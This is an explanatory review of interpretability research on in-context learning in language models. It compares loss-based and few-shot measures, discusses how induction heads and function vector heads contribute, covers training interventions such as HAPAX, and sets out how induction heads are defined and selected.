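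Olsson and colleagues call few-shot learning a micro perspective on in-context learning and falling loss a macro perspective. They chose to measure loss because it is general, although it does not isolate particular behaviours. They say that it correlates, on average, with performance on specific tasks, and anyone who applies their results to few-shot learning relies on that correlation.

The two measures differ partly because falling loss is measured from the 50th token. Olsson and colleagues chose this position because some basic properties of the text, such as its language and document type, are clear by then. But ten word pairs like "sea: mer" take up only about 50 tokens. If a model identifies the task that quickly, most of the improvement comes before the measurement begins.

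### What moves the token-loss difference

Copying alone can produce most of a typical token-loss difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can copy 20% of tokens at position 50 and 35% at position 500, and that copying lowers the loss on each of them by 2 nats. Copying then lowers the average loss by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 nats at position 50 and by 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 nats at position 500. This adds 0.3 nats to the token-loss difference, even if the model cannot do any few-shot task that requires more than copying.

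Few-shot ability might have little effect on the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500. Suppose that 0.5% of tokens at position 500, and none at position 50, complete a list of examples whose rule the model can infer, and that inferring the rule lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 3 nats. Few-shot ability would then add only 0.015 nats to the difference, so a model could gain or lose the ability entirely without a visible change in the curve.

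Tokens that a model could copy are common in real text. Şahin and colleagues found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context window. Fewer tokens than that depend on copying, because a model can often predict a common pair, such as "of the", without using the earlier occurrence.

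Part of the difference also comes from the text and not from the model. The loss at position n has two components:

L(n) = H(n) + D(n).

H(n) is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities of the next token given everything before it. D(n) is the model's additional loss. The token-loss difference is therefore

[H(50) − H(500)] + [D(50) − D(500)].

More context cannot make an ideal predictor worse on average, so H(n) does not rise with n if the statistics of the text stay the same throughout. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that H(n) falls as a power law. Because H(n) depends only on the text, the same model can have different token-loss differences on different collections of text. With other kinds of data, loss can vary with position in a very different way. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reports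 that the loss of image models is largest for the first pixels and near the centre of the image.

### Where the measures diverge

Few-shot performance improves with model size, while the token-loss difference barely changes. Brown and colleagues compared models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance often widened with size. Yet the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. If this difference measured few-shot ability, the two models should be about equally good at learning from examples.

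The two measures can also move in opposite directions during training. Kapl and colleagues calculated the token-loss difference from average losses at positions 40–60 and 490–510. In their ordinary, depth-grown and looped models, this difference declined because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of late ones, yet few-shot performance improved. They trained each model only once, and their regular checkpoints were too far apart to show induction heads first forming. Still, a good measure of few-shot ability should not fall while few-shot performance improves.

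A model can have a larger token-loss difference because it predicts early tokens badly. The looped model of Kapl and colleagues has a larger difference than the ordinary model, but its loss starts higher and is still somewhat higher at the end of a 4,096-token text. The grown model's loss also starts higher, but it matches the ordinary model's at around position 1,000 and is lower after that.

On GSM8K maths problems, the grown and looped models both beat the ordinary one with every number of examples tested, from zero to eight. The grown model's lead widened with more examples, while the looped model's lead had almost disappeared at eight. The token-loss difference suggests that the looped model uses context better than the ordinary one, but its GSM8K results with more examples do not.

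### Different heads matter for each measure

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* allows a more direct comparison because Yin and Steinhardt measured both quantities after removing heads. They calculated the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of training data. In models with more than about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top FV heads affected this difference more than removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads. Removing FV heads did more harm to few-shot accuracy.

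This reversal suggests that removing FV heads does not simply damage the models more, since greater overall damage should have shown up on both measures. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important reason their conclusion differs from that of earlier work.

The way the heads were selected probably explains part of the reversal. Choosing FV heads by their FV score gives them an advantage on few-shot accuracy, and choosing induction heads by their induction score probably gives them a similar advantage on the token-loss difference.

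The token-loss result also depends on model size. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had no significant effect compared with removing random heads. In the larger models, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing FV heads, but the gap shrank as size increased, and the largest model had only 7 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues never removed heads from their large models, so this is valuable causal evidence that induction heads contribute to falling loss beyond very small models. However, it doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference, only that they matter more than FV heads.

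Kapl and colleagues found the same reversal in all three of their models. They also measured how much the loss rose at each position after they removed 9% of the heads. After the first few tokens, removing FV heads initially raised the loss more than removing induction heads did. That effect then largely levelled off, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than FV heads for predicting late tokens, but in the ordinary model FV heads remained more important.

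FV heads can matter more than induction heads for the loss on late tokens and still matter less for the token-loss difference, because that measure is the difference between the losses on early and late tokens. The following invented numbers show how.

| Heads removed | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Fall in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV heads | 0.30 nats | 0.30 nats | 0 |
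| Induction heads | 0.05 nats | 0.15 nats | 0.10 nats |

Removing the FV heads does twice as much harm at the 500th token but leaves the difference unchanged. These heads might still depend on context, for example by using information about the topic or format that the model already has by the 50th token and that helps equally from then on.

Kapl and colleagues also removed heads differently for the two measures. They replaced the heads' outputs at every position when measuring loss, but only at the last token of the prompt and while the model generated its answer when measuring few-shot accuracy. In the few-shot tests, the model could therefore still use whatever the induction heads contributed while it read the examples. This makes the few-shot results weaker evidence against induction heads than the loss results are for them.

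### Tokens that copying cannot predict

Şahin and colleagues tested how much of the sudden rise in the token-loss difference comes from copying. They recalculated the difference on texts in which an induction head could not correctly predict either the 50th or the 500th token. In their ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, the sudden rise appeared on the full set of texts but disappeared on the selected texts.

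They made the same comparison for a model they had trained without rewarding predictions that induction could make. Its token-loss difference appeared to get worse during training when measured on all texts, but on the selected texts it was statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary model's. The model would therefore seem to have failed to learn from context by the usual measure, but not by the recalculated one.

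This is strong evidence that the sudden rise mostly reflects copying. It is weaker evidence that no other ability appears at the same time, because learning to copy can make predictions worse on the selected texts, as it did for "Mrs Potter". Such mistakes are probably more common at the 500th token, where the current token is more likely to have appeared earlier in the text. Suppose, for illustration, that copying raises the loss by 0.2 nats on 30% of the selected tokens at position 50 and on 60% of those at position 500. The token-loss difference then falls by 0.06 nats, which could cancel out a sudden gain of the same size from another ability.

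Selecting the texts also changes which tokens are compared. Common pairs such as "of the" have usually appeared before the 500th token, so the tokens that remain at that position are likely to be rarer and harder to predict than those at the 50th. This lowers the recalculated difference in every model. It has less effect on the shape of the curve during training, because every checkpoint is tested on the same tokens.

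Near-copies cause the opposite problem. The token for "National" with a space before it differs from the one without, but the ordinary model represents them with similar vectors, and a head could use one to predict the other. Şahin and colleagues therefore also excluded tokens that the model could predict from similar pairs. In a model they had trained without rewarding such near-copies, the token-loss difference on the remaining tokens still increased during training. Context evidently helps with some predictions that exact or approximate copying of token pairs cannot explain.

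### Copied answers in few-shot prompts

Few-shot accuracy can also partly reflect copying, even on tasks that researchers classify as abstractive. If a task has only a few possible answers, the right one often appears among the examples, and a model can do fairly well by favouring the answers it has just seen.

Şahin and colleagues tested their models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. They then repeated the test with examples chosen so that none had the same answer as the question. The table shows the ordinary model's accuracy.

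| Type of task | Number of tasks | Usual examples | Right answer excluded from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 28.6% | 25.7% |
| Linguistic | 4 | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Knowledge | 11 | 18.1% | 12.4% |
| Translation | 8 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Sentence-level | 3 | 39.2% | 4.7% |
| All | 34 | 20.6% | 15.1% |

The three sentence-level tasks account for more than half of the fall in average accuracy. Translation and linguistic tasks, whose answers rarely repeat, are unaffected. Research that averages over many tasks may therefore combine tasks where copying helps a great deal with tasks where it doesn't help at all.

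The usual test gives too much credit for copying, but the stricter test probably exaggerates how much the model relies on it. In a two-label task, excluding the right label leaves only examples with the wrong one. A model that had learned the task well from such examples might reasonably infer that only one label is possible, and the stricter test can penalise that inference.

### Recognising a task and learning one

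A model can also benefit from examples without learning anything new, because they may only help it recognise a task it already knows from training. Brown and colleagues deliberately used "in-context learning" for both learning a new task from examples and recognising a known one.

Little of a model's few-shot accuracy may come from the examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly without examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more, so it reached about 90% of its few-shot accuracy without any examples. Examples about other questions can hardly supply the missing facts, so most of the gain probably comes from showing the model what kind of answer is wanted.

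Examples with wrong answers can still help, as Todd and colleagues' results with shuffled answers showed. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in examples for classification and multiple-choice tasks with random ones, and performance barely fell in a range of models, including GPT-3. On those tasks, the models evidently did not need the examples to show which label went with which input.

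*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan et al., 2023) separated task recognition from task learning. Random labels test task recognition because they still show the format and the possible answers. Arbitrary symbols that consistently replace the real labels test task learning because the model must work out each symbol's meaning from the examples. Pan and colleagues found that task recognition alone gave fairly good performance but did not improve much with larger models or more examples. Task learning emerged as models grew, and it improved with more examples.

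Induction should matter more for task learning than for task recognition. Finding a similar example and copying its label is a good strategy when the labels are arbitrary but consistent. It does not help when they are random, so accuracy that survives random labels must come from something other than induction. Crosbie and Shutova's results for Llama-3-8B fit this distinction, since removing the top induction heads did far more harm on reviews labelled "Foo" and "Bar" than on the same reviews with ordinary labels. But the two kinds of learning do not rely on entirely separate heads, since *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* found that induction heads also rank fairly high among the heads that recognise labels.

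Kapl and colleagues used a newer experiment to distinguish between learning from context and recalling what the model learned in training. They trained small transformers on prompts with eight labelled images of handwritten characters and one more to label. Each character always had the same label, and every prompt included other images of the character to be labelled. A model could therefore find the right label in the prompt or remember it from training, and its accuracy on these prompts could not show which it did.

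They used two further tests to find out:

- To test learning from context, they used characters that the model had never seen and assigned the labels afresh in every prompt.
- To test recall, they used familiar characters but left them out of the examples.

Learning from context improved early in training and then gradually declined as recall improved, so a model's performance on familiar tasks can stay high while its ability to learn new ones gets worse. The grown and looped models kept more of their ability to learn from context than the ordinary 12-layer model, but were worse at recall. When Kapl and colleagues instead reassigned the labels in every training prompt, recall didn't help, and all the models eventually learned from context almost perfectly.

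### What each measure can test

The token-loss difference is the right measure for the claim that Olsson and colleagues made. Researchers can also use it on two-layer models that would fail most few-shot tests. It does not make the claim about induction heads true by definition, because even if most of the difference comes from copying, components other than induction heads could do the copying, as they do in the copy-paste models of Godey and Artzi.

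Few-shot accuracy is closer than falling loss to what users care about, and researchers can choose tasks that isolate a particular ability. Its main weakness is that the result depends on which tasks they choose. Comparing accuracy with and without examples helps to separate what the examples contribute from what the model already knew, but it cannot show whether the model learned the task from the examples or recognized a task it already knew.

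Different versions of the hypothesis therefore need different tests.

| Claim about induction heads | Suitable measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| They produce most of the fall in loss between early and late tokens | Token-loss difference on all texts, with the loss at each position reported too | Changes in early predictions also affect the difference |
| They help with more than literal copying | Token-loss difference on tokens that copying cannot predict | Late tokens are harder, and copying can mislead the model |
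| Models need them to learn a new rule from examples | Few-shot accuracy with consistent but arbitrary labels | The labels are in the prompt, so copying is part of the task |
| Models need them to produce answers that are not in the prompt | Few-shot accuracy with the right answer excluded from the examples | The model may only have to recognise a familiar task |

Artificial languages avoid some of these difficulties. Kapl and colleagues tested small models on the automaton task that Akyürek and colleagues had designed. The researchers know which symbols each automaton allows next, so they can compare a model's probabilities with the correct ones at every position. This measures learning from context without uncertainty about how predictable the text is. The grown and looped models came closer to the correct probabilities than the ordinary one, and their advantage peaked at around the fourth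 string. But matching the last two or three symbols works well on these strings, so the test cannot distinguish induction from more abstract learning.

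## Training models with less reward for copying

Induction heads could matter for few-shot learning even if a finished model hardly needs them. A model might have to develop them before it can form function vector (FV) heads, which matter more for few-shot accuracy at the end of training. Ablating induction heads in a trained model can't test this, because the FV heads have already formed.

### Heads that change role during training

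The idea comes from Yin and Steinhardt's measurements of each head's induction and FV scores across the Pythia checkpoints. Many of the heads that ended up as strong FV heads had high induction scores early in training. They reached those scores at about the same time as the heads that stayed induction heads, and to a similar level. From around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens), their induction scores gradually declined while their FV scores rose. No head changed from an FV head into an induction head.

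Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain this:

- Induction heads are an early version of FV heads. A model learns induction first because it is simpler, and training later converts some of these heads to the FV mechanism, which works better for few-shot tasks.
- FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head that seems to change role has taken on extra work, and its induction score falls because its attention is now spread over more kinds of tokens.

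They lean towards the first, though it does not explain why some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training. In the abstract of the published version, they only "speculate" that induction makes the FV mechanism easier to learn.

The head histories fit both conjectures. If a head's induction score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, it may have mostly abandoned induction, or it may still do induction on some inputs and something else on others. A score based only on random tokens cannot distinguish the two. It is also unsurprising that no FV head became an induction head, because FV heads appear about 15,000 steps after induction heads, when the model already has the induction heads it needs. The same order would appear if the two mechanisms were unrelated.

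A third possibility is that some heads are well placed for both jobs. A head in the middle layers can read what previous-token heads have written, which might help it with induction early in training and with recognising tasks later. Such a head could have become an FV head without ever doing induction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether FV heads still develop.

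### Dropping the loss on tokens that induction can predict

Şahin and colleagues ran a similar test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Their method, HAPAX, leaves the training text unchanged but ignores the model's loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted.

The rule looks at pairs of neighbouring tokens. If the current token and the next one have already appeared side by side in the same context window, the prediction of the next one does not count. The training loss is the average over the remaining positions U:

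loss = −(1/|U|) × Σ log p(token at t | all earlier tokens), summed over the positions t in U.

In the sentence "the cat chased the dog and the dog chased the cat", with each word as one token, the first few predictions all count because no pair has repeated yet. The table shows some of the later predictions.

| Token to predict | Token before it | What followed that token earlier | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
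| first "dog" | the | cat | Yes |
| second "dog" | the | cat, dog | No |
| second "chased" | dog | and | Yes |
| last "the" | chased | the | No |
| last "cat" | the | cat, dog, dog | No |

Three of the ten predictions are ignored. The second "chased" still counts because the word has not followed "dog" before.

The rule removes the reward for copying and also penalises it. Predictions count only where the correct token has never followed the current one earlier in the text, so a head that promotes whatever came next last time is always wrong there. HAPAX models learn to avoid repeating token pairs, which affects their few-shot test results.

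Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, using the Pythia models' settings and text from the Pile. Both processed 41.7 billion tokens in 19,900 steps. The HAPAX model received no training signal from 13.2 billion (31.7%) of those tokens.

The HAPAX model loses nearly a third of its training signal, so it might copy badly just because it has learned less. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens in each text, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model completed repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The difference evidently comes from which tokens are ignored, not how many. However, the control run stopped there, so it provides little evidence about few-shot learning, which mostly develops later.

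### Attempts to remove induction heads directly

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly. They first penalized prefix-matching attention on random sequences. The model learned to avoid this attention pattern on those sequences but kept using it to copy natural text. When they applied the penalty to the training text instead, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still learned to repeat random tokens by reading the information it needed from the position next to the usual one.

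They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose score rose above 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced about three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. When they also reset the optimiser's stored information about those heads, training stalled.

Models seem to learn some way to copy as long as copying helps them predict the text. The penalty experiment also shows that low prefix-matching scores don't prove that a model has stopped copying, so copying has to be tested separately.

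### How much copying remains

At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random sequences was about a third of the ordinary model's (66% lower). That was probably still higher than its own accuracy at step 5,000, so it seems to have become somewhat better at copying random tokens even though training never rewarded copying. On passages of natural text that appear twice in a row, its accuracy fell as training went on, as one would expect if it was learning not to repeat earlier text.

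The HAPAX model also has fewer heads that reach high prefix-matching scores. Only one head ever scores above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Prefix matching develops gradually in the HAPAX model, over about 1,800 steps, while the scores of those 12 heads in the ordinary model rise suddenly and then decline.

Many of the remaining high-scoring heads do not copy. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model. Six of the ten in the HAPAX model make the attended token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. The attended token is the one that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and suppressing it is useful when training counts only the predictions where that token is wrong.

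Şahin and colleagues think some prefix matching survives because previous-token heads form for other reasons, such as joining word fragments, and later heads can match on their output almost by accident. To test this, they took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model with its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads, which had not been trained, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The increase is small, but the three heads responsible also ranked among the top five in the fully trained model. Some heads therefore seem to start with a slight tendency towards prefix matching.

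### Few-shot accuracy with less copying

Şahin and colleagues compared the two models on their 34 abstractive tasks, both with ordinary examples and with the right answer excluded from the examples. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Type of task | Ordinary examples: ordinary model | Ordinary examples: HAPAX | Right answer excluded: ordinary model | Right answer excluded: HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
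| Algorithmic | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The HAPAX model does almost as well as the ordinary model when given ordinary examples, and better when the examples exclude the right answer. The ordinary model's small lead comes entirely from the three sentence-level tasks. On the other 31 tasks, the ordinary model averages about 18.8%, compared with 20.4% for the HAPAX model.

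On some tasks the HAPAX model does much better than the ordinary model. It names the right capital 42.3% of the time, compared with 29.6%, and forms the right past tense 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3%. If models had to form strong induction heads before they could do this kind of few-shot learning, the HAPAX model should have done much worse.

But each version of the test favours one of the models. The ordinary model tends to repeat answers from the examples, which helps when the right answer is often among them, while the HAPAX model tends to avoid repeating them, which helps when the right answer never is. Sentiment classification shows both effects clearly because it has very few possible answers. With ordinary examples, the ordinary model scores 64.6% and the HAPAX model 17.4%. When the examples exclude the right answer, the ordinary model scores 2.7% and the HAPAX model 36.8%.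 Neither pair of scores is a good measure of how well the models judge sentiment.

The 7-point lead when the right answer is excluded is therefore poor evidence that HAPAX improves few-shot learning. The linguistic and translation tasks are a fairer comparison because their answers rarely repeat, and the HAPAX model leads there too. But part of that lead may come from copying fewer wrong answers from the examples, such as "Athens" when asked for the capital of Egypt. Counting how many of the ordinary model's wrong answers come from the examples would show how large this part is.

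The HAPAX model is much worse than the ordinary model on extractive tasks. Its accuracy at picking the first of five listed words is 17.1%, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary model and 20% for random guessing among the five. Its accuracy at finding a person's name in a sentence is 19.9%, compared with 72.0%. It shows a significant gain on only one extractive task. These losses fit the view that induction heads matter for finding and reusing an answer in the prompt, but some of them may come from the model's learned tendency to avoid repetition rather than from an inability to find the answer.

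### Is induction a necessary stage?

FV heads still develop in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues also found that removing them harms abstractive few-shot accuracy more than removing the heads with high prefix-matching scores. Since only one head in this model was ever a strong induction head, any other FV heads must have formed without first being strong induction heads. This makes it hard to maintain the strong version of the precursor conjecture, in which FV heads can only develop from strong induction heads.

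The weaker version, that induction helps FV heads develop, predicts that few-shot ability should appear later in a model with little induction. Şahin and colleagues found no such delay when they excluded the right answers. In two further pairs of training runs, both models in each pair stayed below 3% until about step 3,000 and then improved together, even though only the ordinary models had gone through the phase change, with their token-loss difference peaking at step 1,600. The HAPAX models had no phase change.

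These runs, however, stop at 18,000 to 19,900 steps, while the Pythia models train for 143,000. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw FV heads emerge near step 16,000 and keep getting stronger until the end of training. If induction mainly helps with this later growth, the HAPAX experiment ended too early to detect it. Şahin and colleagues also did not trace the HAPAX model's FV heads back through training, so some of those heads may have gone through a stage of weak induction.

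A model may normally use a mechanism that it could do without, and the HAPAX model may have learned few-shot tasks in a way that ordinary models don't. In one ablation that supports this possibility, removing just the two strongest previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero, while the HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually. Şahin and colleagues conclude that HAPAX spreads in-context learning over more components.

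Previous-token heads are the first half of the induction circuit, so an ordinary model may well depend on that circuit for abstractive tasks. It may also depend on these heads for something else, such as reading words split into several tokens. Either way, the HAPAX result shows that few-shot learning can develop with little induction, but not that it normally does.

### Stricter suppression and larger models

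The HAPAX model can still copy to some extent, so its remaining induction heads might be enough to support few-shot learning. To test this, Şahin and colleagues trained a stricter version whose loss also ignores near-repeats. Two tokens count as the same if their initial vectors in the trained ordinary model have a cosine similarity above 0.3. This rule removes 52.5% of tokens from the loss, and the resulting model's accuracy on repeated random sequences is 89% lower than the ordinary model's.

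This time, few-shot accuracy falls as well. With ordinary examples, the stricter model averages 10.9% on the abstractive tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the right answer is excluded from the examples, the averages are 12.8% and 15.1%. This could mean that a little induction is necessary, and that the first HAPAX model had just enough.

The results for individual tasks suggest a different explanation. The stricter model is better than the ordinary one at translation (7.9% against 4.3%) and about as good at capitals (29.1% against 29.6%), but much worse at plurals (23.4% against 63.9%) and past tenses (38.9% against 55.3%). Words such as "dog" and "dogs" probably have similar vectors. If "the dog" has already appeared, the rule would then ignore the prediction of "dogs" in "the dogs", so the model gets less training in choosing between word forms. That would lower accuracy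 on these tasks whether or not they depend on induction. Ignoring a random 52.5% of tokens would show how much of the overall decline comes from learning from fewer tokens, but there is no such control.

Şahin and colleagues also trained an ordinary and a HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters on 52.4 billion tokens. The HAPAX model scored higher than the ordinary model on the abstractive tasks, 25.2% to 23.0% with ordinary examples and 30.3% to 18.4% when the examples excluded the right answer. The bias against repeating answers was even clearer at this size. On sentiment, the HAPAX model scored 28.8% with ordinary examples and 86.7% when the examples excluded the right answer.

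All these models are weak compared with the models people use. With 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model and the first HAPAX model translate fewer than one word in ten correctly and find an antonym less than 3% of the time. But the models of this size improve on most tasks when they get five examples instead of one, so the examples evidently help. Models this small can't do more difficult few-shot learning, so whether the result extends to it is unknown.

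Most of the figures also come from a single training run for each method. Two further pairs of runs, on different hardware and with a different number format, gave similar results. In these runs, the two ordinary models had eight and nine heads that scored above 0.8, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models.

### Turning the reward up as well as down

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, both raised and lowered the reward for copying, using a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters and 16 heads. They estimated how giving each token slightly more weight in training would affect each head, rather than writing a rule for which tokens to ignore. One pattern in these estimates linked the induction circuit to repeated pairs of tokens. They then multiplied the loss on these tokens by zero, one, two or four, and trained four new models at each setting.

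With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three.

This confirms, with more training runs than HAPAX, that a particular part of ordinary text causes induction heads to form. It is only indirect evidence about in-context learning, because Wang and Murfet measured the heads and not few-shot accuracy, which would probably be low in a model this small. But their method could be used in larger models to test whether *more* induction improves few-shot learning.

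### Adding text that encourages induction

Sabry and Belz asked that question in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. For one set of models, they inserted snippets into the training data, each made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. A second set got snippets with the second half in reverse order, and a third got a mixture of both. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and models of the same size trained for the same number of steps.

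The snippets did not consistently improve few-shot learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, average scores were almost the same with and without them. At 1 billion parameters, for example, the best model with snippets scored 24.3% and the model trained only on natural text scored 24.2%. Because the benchmarks include multiple-choice tests, averages this low suggest that the models were often close to guessing, so the scores were unlikely to show any benefit. On 19 simpler tasks from the collection by Todd and colleagues, the snippets made little difference at the two smaller model sizes. At the largest size, the model trained only on natural text was clearly better.

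Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism doesn't make a model rely on it. This fits their results for the smaller models, where induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier and in slightly greater numbers, but few-shot accuracy hardly changed.

In the 1-billion-parameter models, however, the snippets did not strengthen induction. The model trained only on natural text had the highest early peaks in induction score, and 12 of the heads selected for measurement had positive scores, compared with 6 in the model trained on repeated snippets. It also did better on few-shot tasks. At this size, stronger induction went together with better few-shot learning, contrary to what the paper's title suggests.

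Sabry and Belz also removed the head with the highest induction score from each layer and compared this with removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on the simpler tasks, first after removing the top heads, then after removing the random ones.

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
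| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With repeated snippets | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both kinds | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Removing the top heads does more harm than removing random heads in every case, and it does the most harm in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets create several induction heads that can stand in for one another, so losing one from each layer matters less. That is plausible, but the data are noisy. In the smallest model trained on natural text, removing random heads *improved* accuracy by 17%, nearly as much as removing the top heads lowered it. Some of the top heads may also have been FV heads.

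Because the number of training steps was fixed, the snippets replaced some natural text, and every model trained on them was worse at predicting such text. The loss was higher by about 0.17 nats per token in the smallest models and 0.06 in the largest. Any benefit from stronger induction would first have had to offset this increase. Random tokens also teach a model to repeat a sequence exactly, but not to work out when repetition is appropriate.

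Increasing the weight of repeated pairs in natural text, as Wang and Murfet did, would avoid adding artificial text. Training billion-parameter models this way and testing them on extractive and abstractive tasks would provide a direct counterpart to HAPAX. The experiment would need a control with extra weight on random tokens, because putting more weight on some predictions leaves less on the rest.

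## What counts as an induction head

Six of the ten strongest prefix-matching heads in the HAPAX model make the matched token less likely. They count as induction heads if the definition requires only prefix-matching attention, but not if it also requires copying. The choice of definition determines how many induction heads a model has, which experiments are evidence about them, and whether anyone can test the claim that they drive in-context learning.

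### Behaviour, mechanism and analogy

Olsson and colleagues admit that their earlier paper, which introduced induction heads, did not define them exactly. They used the name for heads that showed several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. In the large models studied in 2022, MLPs make the mechanisms hard to read from the weights, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads there as heads that do both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens.

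Many later studies, including those by Godey and Artzi and by Crosbie and Shutova, identify induction heads by prefix matching alone, which can select both heads that promote a repetition and heads that suppress it. Removing both kinds together could understate how much the copying heads contribute.

In *some common confusion about induction heads*, a LessWrong post, Variengien contrasts the behavioural definition with a mechanistic one, in which an induction head is the second head of the two-head circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in small models. Variengien complains that writers often mix the two definitions. They introduce induction heads as that circuit, then say that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. The second claim is about heads in large models, which researchers have identified only by behaviour. Mixing the definitions leads many people to believe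 wrongly that researchers know how induction heads work in large models.

A head that uses the two-head circuit passes the random-token test, but a head can also pass without using the circuit. For example, some heads in GPT-2 pass but seem to find the next token by shifting positions. In his glossary, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda avoids this ambiguity by using "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for any head that shows the behaviour.

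Under the broadest definition, an induction head works by analogy, completing the sequence A′ B′ … A with B, where A′ resembles A and B′ resembles B. Literal induction is the special case in which A′ is the same token as A, and B′ the same as B. The 2022 hypothesis uses this definition but also requires the mechanism to be the same as, or similar to, the one in small models.

### What the random-token test misses

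The test shows only what a head does when repetition is the only clue to the next token, because the tokens are random. Variengien suspects that some heads process context in complicated ways on ordinary text and fall back on induction only when the text is random.

For example, researchers have traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Four of the heads involved are in the top 10% of the model's heads for both prefix matching and copying, so all four would count as induction heads by behaviour. But the random-token scores do not show that these heads have different roles. The two in layers 5 and 6 pass information through intermediate heads to the two in layer 9, which help write the name.

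The test can also miss heads that rely heavily on context. Variengien describes an experiment on GPT-2 small in which researchers replaced the distant part of a head's input with text from an unrelated sequence and measured how much the model's loss rose. Some heads with low induction scores depended strongly on distant context. The experiment does not show whether these heads do something like induction that only works on natural text, or something completely different.

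Heads that pass the test differ in ways it may not detect. In a short conference paper on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Saanum (2025) examined prompts in which several different tokens had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Some induction heads mostly attended to the first of these tokens and others to the last. When a random sequence appears only twice, there is only one such token to attend to, so the test would not distinguish these heads.

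Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic report a similar problem with narrow tests in general, which is that a high score on one task does not show that a head does only that task. In *HeadVis* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting attention heads, they re-examined a head in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied because it helps track the length of a line. On a broad range of text, the head also connects the two halves of years such as "1776" and the pieces of long words.

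### Where to draw the line

Researchers also have to decide how high a head must score to count as an induction head. Some select a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring heads, and others select every head that passes a fixed score. The first three rows below show how many of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads each percentage would select, and the last two show how many heads passed a fixed score in two other models.

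| Rule | Model | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | Llama-3-8B | 10 |
| Top 2% | Llama-3-8B | 20 |
| Top 3% | Llama-3-8B | 31 |
| Score above 0.3 | Godey and Artzi's ordinary models, 768 heads | 13 to 15, about 2% |
| Score above 0.8 at some point in training | Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, 128 heads | 12, about 9% |

Crosbie and Shutova used the top 1% and 3% of heads, and Yin and Steinhardt used the top 2%. None of these cutoffs has a special justification, and the share of heads with high scores differs from model to model.

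A fixed percentage can therefore exclude strong induction heads or include weak ones. In the model Şahin and colleagues trained, the top 2% would be two or three heads, leaving out at least nine that at some point scored above 0.8. In Godey and Artzi's copy-paste models, only four heads score above 0.3, so the top 2% would also include eleven heads that score no higher than 0.3. Removing the top 2% would leave most of the induction heads in the first case, but in the second it would remove all of them along with many other heads.

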